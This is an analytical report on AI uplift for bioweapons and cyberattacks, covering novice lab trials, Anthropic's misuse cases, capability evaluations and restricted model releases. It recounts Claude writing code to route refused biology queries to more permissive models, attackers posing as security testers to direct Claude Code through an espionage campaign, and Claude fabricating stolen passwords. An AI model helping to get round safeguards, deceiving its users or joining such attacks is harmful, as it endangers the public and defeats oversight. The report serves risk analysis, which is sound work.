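On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without. The researchers had given every participant the paper the task was based on, while the models had to find suitable literature themselves. Zhang and colleagues think this probably reduced the room for improvement, since the novices without models already had the most useful source.

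### Why the two trials disagree

The trials used much the same models, so newer AI doesn't explain the difference. One reason for the difference is that experts write test questions in precise terms and include the relevant facts, while a beginner whose cultured cells have died may not know how to describe the problem. Photographs could help, but 40 percent of the participants who had access to models in the laboratory trial never uploaded one.

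Mistakes also do more damage in the laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer affects only one question. A wrong choice of materials can waste days, and it ruins all the later steps that depend on it. A novice has trouble catching the error, because recognizing bad advice takes some of the knowledge that the advice was supposed to replace.

Part of the difference is statistical. Zhang and colleagues collected many answers from each of the ten people in their written tests, so they could detect a moderate improvement across all of them. The main laboratory measure produced one result per participant after eight weeks, and nearly all the results were failures. A model could help participants with many small decisions without changing that measure.

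Newer tests are meant to be closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) says that existing benchmarks rely on images and charts selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records from drug discovery and genomics up to the point of a decision, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge, but a novice couldn't supply that hint.

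### The sceptic's reading and the developer's

Rodriguez and colleagues recount that some people took the laboratory trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against amateur attackers, while others thought it showed only that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. On the sceptical reading, companies inferred a danger from exam scores, and the danger mostly disappeared when somebody tested it. Experts and superforecasters had expected 27 percent of the people with models to complete the core tasks, but about 5 percent did. The virologist Michael Imperiale told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly virus isn't as simple as the basic procedure makes it sound.

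The sceptic is right that the trial didn't find the large effect people expected, but a result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that there was no difference. The trial could easily have missed a doubling. It also tested ordinary volunteers, who had little reason to keep working after a session ended, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

Developers say that much has changed since then. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 could "outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks" (quoted in Hindustan Times). Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this some independent support in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal anything about new models, but that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk.

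But developers could have argued much the same in June 2025. Claude Opus 4 already beat experts on virology questions when the trial began, yet participants who could use it did no better on the main measure than those who couldn't. A still higher exam score is therefore weak evidence that a novice would now succeed. The transcripts are better evidence because they show particular errors that held people back and that newer models avoid.

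The pace of progress since then has varied. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, found OpenAI's newest model highly capable in biology, but with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. This is consistent with both readings, since a model may be far ahead of those of mid-2025 without being far ahead of last summer's.

### What each side should expect from a repeat

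If the sceptic is right, a trial with current models would produce more people with a workable plan but few more who complete the task. Fewer participants would fail at choosing materials, and more would fail at carrying out the work. The success rate among people with a workable plan would also fall below 41 percent, because less capable participants would start the lab work with good instructions and then make mistakes.

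A developer who thinks bad advice was the main obstacle should expect completions to rise along with the number of workable plans. If all 60 people who requested materials for the DNA task had had a workable plan, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the internet group, so the uplift would be about 1.8-fold. If better models had also led the other 17 people to attempt the task, at the same success rate, it would be about 2.2-fold. To produce a fivefold uplift on this task, models would have to raise the success rate above 90 percent, so they would also have to prevent nearly all the hands-on failures.

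A repeat of the trial would need more participants or a better measure. If the internet group again succeeded about 6.6 percent of the time, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A trial that counted workable plans and intermediate steps would need fewer people, but those are further removed from what a successful attacker has to do.

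Even if language models greatly helped novices in the laboratory, an attacker would still have to complete the other stages of an attack. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the results of the 2025 trial and one another's forecasts.

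As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as yet to come. The original trial took a team of four more than a year of full-time work, according to METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. METR thinks the next one could be quicker, and that a lack of people able to run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than a lack of money.

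## Biological research by trained scientists and state laboratories

The novices in Active Site's trial had trouble choosing the right materials and handling them. A virologist at a government institute has done both for years, and also has colleagues, equipment and a budget. A model can help such a person in other ways, by saving time on reading, data analysis and writing, providing expertise the team lacks, or suggesting an approach nobody on the team would have thought of.

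Saving time may matter less than it seems. Suppose a project takes two years, and its scientists spend a fifth of that time on reading, analysis and writing. A model that makes this work five times as fast shortens the project to a little over 20 months, because the experiments take as long as before. A team that can't proceed without a rare specialist would gain much more from a model that could replace that person. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes this second situation.

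Far fewer people could use expert uplift than novice uplift, but they would be much more likely to succeed in the laboratory. A government program doesn't depend on one person's determination. It is harder to show that a model made the difference, though, since a well-equipped state laboratory could often have succeeded without one.

### Gain of function and dual use

Gain-of-function research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger biological property. The term is broad and includes uncontroversial work, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin. The controversial experiments are those that might make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Scientists do them to learn which changes in a wild virus are warning signs, and to develop vaccines and treatments. But the results could also help someone deliberately make a more dangerous virus, and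 an altered virus could escape from the laboratory.

Specialists call knowledge "dual-use" when it has both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines.

Even the scientists sometimes don't know whether their work is meant for weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the program's real purpose only after a promotion. A scientist's sincere account of a project may therefore be wrong, and an AI company that sees only the scientist's questions knows even less about the project's purpose.

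### Five research projects that used Claude

Anthropic published its report on September 10, 2026. Most of it concerns misuse outside biology, but it includes five cases of research that the company thought could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries. None of the five cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

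In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in a region where the company doesn't offer Claude. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse.

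Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The developer returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that steered biology questions toward more permissive models, because the developer had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya project also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

Another researcher, who worked on bird flu, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project, which was at a very early stage, studied how the virus adapts to mammals and included plans to engineer viruses that might be better able to cause a pandemic. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class.

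The classifiers did much less to stop work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind smallpox and mpox. A reseller with more than a dozen customers had opened an account under a random email address. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifiers did not block the conversation because the stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus.

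Anthropic's classifier also let through most of the work of two researchers who studied venoms and toxins, which can poison people but can't spread from person to person. One built a catalog of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the system could also have designed harmful compounds. The other redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research program, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in quarterly progress reports vague. Anthropic says the classifier behaved as intended in both cases, because the company had built it to keep novices from making known weapons.

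These five cases are a selection of the most notable, so they don't show how common such work is. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and an unstated number had notable dual-use potential.

### What the concealment shows

The people in all five cases got around Anthropic's regional blocks. Giving a false location is almost no evidence of bad intent, because everyone in an unsupported region has to get around the blocks to use Claude, whether they are designing a weapon or studying wheat.

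The instruction to keep toxin descriptions vague is more suspicious, because it hid the subject of the research as well as the researcher's location. A weapons program would have reason to give it, but so would a scientist protecting unpublished results, or one whose government treats the whole research program as confidential.

The evidence about the chikungunya platform is also ambiguous. Its developer worked to avoid Claude's refusals, which shows that the developer knew what Claude would refuse. But according to Anthropic, the developer wanted to improve the service for academic customers whom the refusals annoyed, which is an ordinary commercial motive. The written results of the research emphasized functions that the virus had lost. This emphasis may have been meant to disguise gain-of-function work, or it may have been accurate.

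Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked groups do significant dual-use research and routinely evade Anthropic's controls to use Claude for it, but does not claim that the cases show an imminent biological threat. The evidence supports this limited conclusion fairly well. Showing that one of the projects was part of a weapons program would require knowing what the laboratory did with the results, which conversations with a chatbot rarely reveal.

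### How much Claude helped

Anthropic gave an explicit estimate of uplift only for the bird flu researcher. It judged the uplift to be limited and mostly "clerical assistance", but its list of what Claude helped with includes thinking up and designing studies, so "modest scientific work" may be a more accurate description. Anthropic says Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't perform expert-level biology research, so Claude probably saved a trained virologist some time but contributed few ideas.

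Anthropic describes Claude's help in the dual-use cases it found as ranging from organizing documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". The orthopoxvirus grant application is probably nearer the upper end, because a scientist might need weeks to write one and Opus 5 took about an hour. But if the funder approved it, the laboratory would still have to do the experiments at the usual speed, and Anthropic did not say whether the science was any good.

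The chikungunya platform's customers could get answers from a competitor's model when Claude refused, so the refusals may not have hindered them much. But a researcher who spends weeks using an old model because the new one is blocked presumably couldn't find anything much better. The two virus cases therefore suggest different conclusions about how well one company's safeguards work when other companies' models are available.

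### Warnings and doubts about the cases

McPhillips reported the findings for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The word "possible" in the headline is suitably cautious, but "blocked" is accurate for only some of the cases. The classifiers stopped the first chikungunya request and limited the bird flu researcher to weak models. In the other three cases they let most of the work through, and Anthropic banned accounts only after investigating them.

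Some biosecurity specialists took the cases as a serious warning. Andy Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, wanted only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he argued that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons, so their researchers should be denied these models. The article also includes a warning that people with bad intentions could "hide in plain sight" by doing seemingly legitimate research.

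Weber's proposal would shut out many harmless scientists along with the dangerous ones, since most of the research Anthropic found in its 30-day check was ordinary. That might be justified if the restriction worked, but Anthropic already excludes whole regions, and the chikungunya platform returned within days of its ban. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partner companies with "zero data retention" agreements, under which nobody stores the conversations. Anthropic now says it needs to verify users and their institutions and keep enough data to notice misuse.

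The National (2026) quoted an anonymous X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". An anonymous post carries little weight, but the complaint is partly right, because virologists elsewhere can't check whether the work was unusual for their field without the names of the institutions or the details of the experiments. Anthropic says it withheld these because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

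The timing also invited suspicion. The radio station WDBO noted that Anthropic planned to go public in the fall, and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation two days earlier, saying the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Anthropic therefore had a reason to look vigilant. But a company that only wanted to look good would probably not have disclosed that its own model helped write the code to get around its refusals.

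Much of the work may well have been normal science. If health authorities know which changes let bird flu adapt to mammals, they can recognize a dangerous strain sooner. Learning how to weaken an orthopoxvirus could help with vaccines, and the venom project might lead to new painkillers. Anthropic concedes these benefits. It was most concerned about the combination of subject, institution and concealment, but each of these has an innocent explanation in at least some cases.

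If the research may be legitimate, one can object that an AI company shouldn't decide whether it goes ahead. A biosafety committee can read the full protocol, inspect the laboratory and hear the scientist's side, while Anthropic has only the conversations. The people it bans may also never learn exactly what it suspected. Anthropic could answer that it withdrew its own product but didn't stop anyone's research. For the venom and toxin accounts, it cited its rules on supported regions rather than a judgment about the science.

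That answer is reasonable while Claude does mostly clerical work. It gets weaker as models become more useful, because a laboratory without access to the best ones might fall far behind. A few companies would in effect decide who can do certain kinds of biology. Governments could take over part of that decision by licensing laboratories and having the companies check the licenses. But licensing would do little about a secret state program, because the state running the program would also issue its license.

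Anthropic's own verification program already sorts users in this way. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), approved biomedical organizations can use Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards. For everyone else, Help Net Security reports, a biology question that Fable blocks goes to Opus 5. Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application, so an expert whose question Fable blocks may still get substantial help if Opus 5's own classifiers allow the request.

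Checking institutions also has limits, because it is better at keeping out impostors than at finding a weapons program inside a respectable institute. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, and Biopreparat's scientists would have had real credentials.

### How Anthropic tests for CB-2

The September cases involved models that Anthropic considered less dangerous than Mythos. To find out what its strongest model could add to an expert team, the company has to set up its own exercises. An exam with an answer key is of little use because CB-2 covers novel weapons, for which no correct answers are known yet.

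Anthropic instead gives teams a demanding but harmless problem as a proxy. For Mythos 5.2, it used two scenarios with 16 participants each. One involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and the other involved rare earths (a group of metals). The teams worked with the model and wrote reports, which graders scored. The blogger thezvi quotes the main results from the November 2026 system card.

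The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, and 8.4 working days without Opus 5.5. Participants judged the task against a 16-hour limit, or two eight-hour days. If the teams used all of that time, they worked about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2 as they would have without it. The figure for Opus 5.5 is about 4.2 times, assuming the same limit. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

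These figures are opinions, because nobody did the work without the model. A comparison group would provide firmer evidence, as it did in the novice trial. The participants' statements also add little to the graders' estimate, since people would naturally say they couldn't do 15 days of work in two.

Such estimates may also differ greatly between exercises. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki and so a weak source, reports an estimate of about 72 working days for one exercise with Mythos 5, the June model. If that is correct, the rise from 8.4 to 15 days is not part of a steady upward trend, and the estimates may depend as much on the task and the graders as on the model.

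According to the wiki, teams of generalist biologists with Mythos 5 did better than specialist teams in that exercise. This result would be worrying if it held up, because CB-2 is about replacing specialists. But with Mythos 5.2, a team of bacteriophage experts produced the best-rated report, which suggests that expertise still helped.

### Why Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2

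The strongest evidence against a high rating is that, according to the system card, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model may have saved its teams 13 working days, but the graders didn't expect the resulting plans to work.

Anthropic traced part of the problem to "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of ideas that differed only slightly from existing work. The company concluded that the model is very good at literature review and computational analysis, but bad at judging novelty and at telling which technical details matter most. These judgments are a large part of what a leading specialist contributes, because a laboratory can run only so many experiments and has to choose which ideas to pursue.

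A model that cannot replace a specialist can still be valuable to one. An expert who recognizes bad ideas could ignore the model's suggestions and use it only for reading and analysis, where it is strong. This expert uplift might have counted under the older, looser version of CB-2. Under the current wording, the conclusion that Mythos 5.2 falls below the threshold is well supported. Thezvi, who disputes Anthropic's finding on automated research, agrees with this conclusion on biology.

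The exercises could still underestimate the model's abilities. The teams reported significant operational problems, some caused by the software around the model and by its use of tools. A state laboratory with months to work could fix problems that a team with 16 hours had to accept.

Specialized biological software may also add to the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an AI agent combined with such software might have abilities that don't appear when evaluators test either one separately. The venom researcher had already used Claude to build a system for designing new molecules. A test in which a team of experts struggles to get the model's tools working is a poor measure of what that combination could do.

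### What score would be high enough

Thezvi's main complaint is that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. The company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgment, which he calls a matter of "vibes". He thinks the judgment was right this time, but he isn't convinced that the method would give warning before a model overcomes the weaknesses that hold current models back.

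Anthropic did set score thresholds for its 2025 planning trial with novices, but the upper one turned out to be unreachable. This is a reason to choose thresholds carefully, and perhaps to be wary of them. With only 16 people in each scenario, one unusually good team or one generous grader could push a score over a threshold. A single score could also fail to measure what matters most, since a model might save a hundred days of reading and still be unable to identify which experiment to run.

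Relying on judgment alone is risky because each new model is only a little better than the one before. If the best feasibility score rose by half a point with every release, it would go from 3 to 7 in eight releases, but no single step would look large enough to change the conclusion. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a score of 6 would count as evidence for CB-2, it could still decide that a model scoring 6 was below the threshold, but it would have to explain why.

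## Cyberattacks and the restricted release of the strongest models

Concern about biological weapons led Anthropic to put the first strong safeguards on a Claude model in May 2025, but the public could still use that model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI announced in September that Astra's most advanced cyber functions would at first go only to a small group of testers. Cyber abilities led developers to restrict release before biological abilities did, largely because software is an easier field for AI than laboratory biology.

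### Why hacking came before biology

In the trial with novices, a wrong choice of materials could waste days, but a program usually works or fails within seconds, and a model can read the error message, change the code and try again. Developers can use the same feedback in training, because a computer can check automatically whether code does what it should.

Hacking also requires no cell cultures, DNA orders or manual skill, whereas someone still has to do the lab work for a biological attack. A hacker can copy the target software onto an ordinary computer and test ideas on it for as long as they can pay for the computing.

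Companies also train their models heavily on code, because customers pay for good programming. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity directly to its general skill with software. A model that can understand and repair a complicated program can also find the flaws in it. Developers can leave material on hacking out of the training data, as Tencent did with Hy4, but leaving out programming would ruin the product.

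Cyber ability is also easier to prove than biological ability. A model can demonstrate an attack by taking over a test network, while graders in Anthropic's exercises on novel biological weapons had to estimate whether a plan would have worked. Some of the apparent gap between the two fields may therefore come from this difference in measurement.

### From a flaw to a failed service

An attack that shuts down an essential service, such as a hospital or a water supply, has several stages. The attacker has to find a flaw in some software, develop an exploit (a working way to use the flaw), get into the victim's network, spread to more important systems, reach the ones that run the service, and keep it down long enough to do serious harm. A stolen password can replace the first two stages. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a "zero-day", because the maker has had zero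 days to fix it.

Spies and thieves usually stop before the last stage because they want data and would rather not be noticed. The evidence about AI is strongest for the early stages and much weaker for the last, partly because researchers can't test an attack on a real hospital, and partly because the harm depends on how quickly engineers restore the service. A model may therefore do very well in tests before anyone uses it for a crime, and criminals may use it for years without causing a catastrophe.

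### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of the targets.

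People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next step. The attackers had persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm employees and claiming that they were testing defenses.

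Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic described as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from Anthropic's analysis of how fast and how often the group sent requests. The company published neither the underlying logs nor the names of the victims, so outsiders can't check the figure. It also measures Claude's share of the labor rather than how much Claude added to the group's abilities. The group was state-backed and could have hired people to do the same work, and it relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude probably helped most by letting a few people attack many organizations at once.

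Claude Code was publicly available, so the attackers needed no special access. Anthropic banned their accounts over about ten days, informed authorities and affected organizations, and improved its classifiers.

### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

In late March 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials that its next model would make large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, together with Project Glasswing, a program to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything similar. Eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By June it was expanding the program to around 200 organizations in more than 15 countries,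 according to 9to5Mac (2026).

No one else could use the model. Anthropic explained in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no developer, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Mythos Preview. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 73 percent of AISI's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test single skills, so AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to carry out the attack.

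Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In a long attack, small differences in reliability at each step greatly affect the chance of finishing. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising a model's success rate at each step from about 96 percent to about 98 percent would raise the number of attempts it finished from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

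A newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also solved the second, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment, and the earlier version had failed at it. These samples are very small. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so the improvement from three to six on the first simulation may be partly luck.

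The main objection to these results, which AISI also raises, is that the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software. The model was also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the attacks started from inside the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access.

That finding is limited to small, weakly defended networks, but plenty of real companies have them. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, for each attempt, and expected results to improve with more computing. At Mythos Preview's launch prices, 100 million tokens would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote. That may not be much cheaper than 20 hours of an expert's time, but experts are scarce, and someone with enough money can run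 many copies of a model at once.

### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, has argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security, he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically.

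AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy, with Mythos Preview completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

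Marcus is closer to being right about software tasks in general. AISI calculated from METR's data that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. GPT-5.5 also matched Mythos Preview's original 3 successes out of 10 on the 32-step attack, which supports Schneier's view that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than its publicity suggested.

But a model that is close to trend can still be dangerous if the trend is steep. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. Marcus's argument is a bigger problem for the policy of holding models back. If competitors are only weeks or months behind, and open-weight models follow them, restricting one model gives defenders only that much extra time. Anthropic accepted this in May, when it wrote that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview and gave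 this as a reason for defenders to hurry.

### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI had planned its evaluations as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High. In August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

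OpenAI based its Critical rating of September 1 on several tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version with 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and found two zero-days that weren't part of the test. Experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system with strong protections. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

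This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, when OpenAI simply could not rule out the danger. Still, OpenAI tested its own model, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how much the experts helped. The Critical definition requires success against many well-protected systems, and the announcement describes only a few. OpenAI may have preferred to give the rating a little early.

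OpenAI restricted Astra differently from how Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. It planned a general release of the model, but only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions at first. Other defenders would get them later through an access program called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. In a test with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the harmful requests that Astra does not refuse.

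This approach lets far more people use a strong model, but its safety depends on safeguards that attackers can keep trying to defeat. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### What spies and criminals did with weaker models

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes the five biology projects, also contains case studies of cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

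One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mail from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The group had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden onto defenders, since attackers could now, "at least in theory", change their tools faster than defenders learned to recognize them.

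Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

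Anthropic says such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators only a year earlier. It gives the example of a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media and obtained about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions. This is a plausible case of uplift, but nobody knows what the activist could have done without Claude. The less experienced attackers were also not all beginners. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that looked for zero-days were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company.

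Like the biology cases, these are a selection of the most notable, but they show that both governments and criminals use AI agents in real attacks, which no simulation could establish. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

There are at least two possible reasons why Fable and Mythos do not appear in the cyber cases: the restrictions may have worked, or attackers may have found the weaker models good enough. There is some evidence that the restrictions worked. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and attacked around thirty AI companies in about four days, but never got access to it. At least one attacker thought a stronger model was worth considerable trouble. But the ShinyHunters cases show that attackers can do a lot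 of damage without a stronger model.

### Wider access to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic briefly limited this class of models to Project Glasswing, then released Fable to the public in June with many cyber tasks blocked. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the US government restricted access to Fable and Mythos that month over safety concerns. The government lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers, and later allowed a smaller group to use Mythos 5 again.

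In November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to more companies in the United States and abroad. Security teams can apply for access through its Cyber Verification Program. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the program can also use the model through Claude Security, a product that searches their code for flaws. The price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million tokens read, and from $125 to $40 per million tokens written. The public version, Fable 5.2, still blocks tasks such as writing exploits and passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8.

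Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows how quickly a restricted model loses its advantage. In a test of 1,829 flaws that were already public, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, found 78.3 percent. Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, found 81.3 percent when Anthropic turned its safeguards off. By November, then, a model from a cheaper class had overtaken Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September. Opus 5.5's safeguards kept customers from using this ability freely, so a reliable way around them would matter almost as much as the theft of Mythos 5.1.

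OpenAI's warning about its own test also applies to this score, because a model may have read about published flaws during training. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers better evidence from actual use. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the number of bugs that Mythos 5.1 had found, even though the bugs left after earlier rounds were fewer and subtler.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

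Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so a better model doesn't automatically favor the attacker. A software maker can search its code for flaws before release, and once a flaw has been fixed everywhere, nobody can exploit it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

That works well for organizations that can afford programmers to fix what the model finds. Much of the world's software, though, depends on open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 of these projects for security flaws. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and about 91 percent were real. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, because they already had too many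 reports to deal with.

Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserved Anthropic's figures from May 22. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the figures again when the project was nearly five months old:

| | May 22 | Nearly five months in |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |
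| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 8% or 17% |

The later count has two values because Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 fixes, while its public dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own published data. He emphasizes that only 0.8 percent of the 26,153 flaws Anthropic claimed to have found had been fixed. That percentage is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, since Anthropic had not yet told them about roughly 90 percent of the flaws. The percentage of reported flaws that had been fixed is a fairer measure, though it is still low.

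In May, Anthropic gave two reasons for the small number of fixes. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some fixes also go unannounced. The first reason was weaker by the time of Garrity's count, because the 90 days had passed for everything reported by May. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been fixed by then. The average presumably leaves out the slow cases, so the true figure will be higher.

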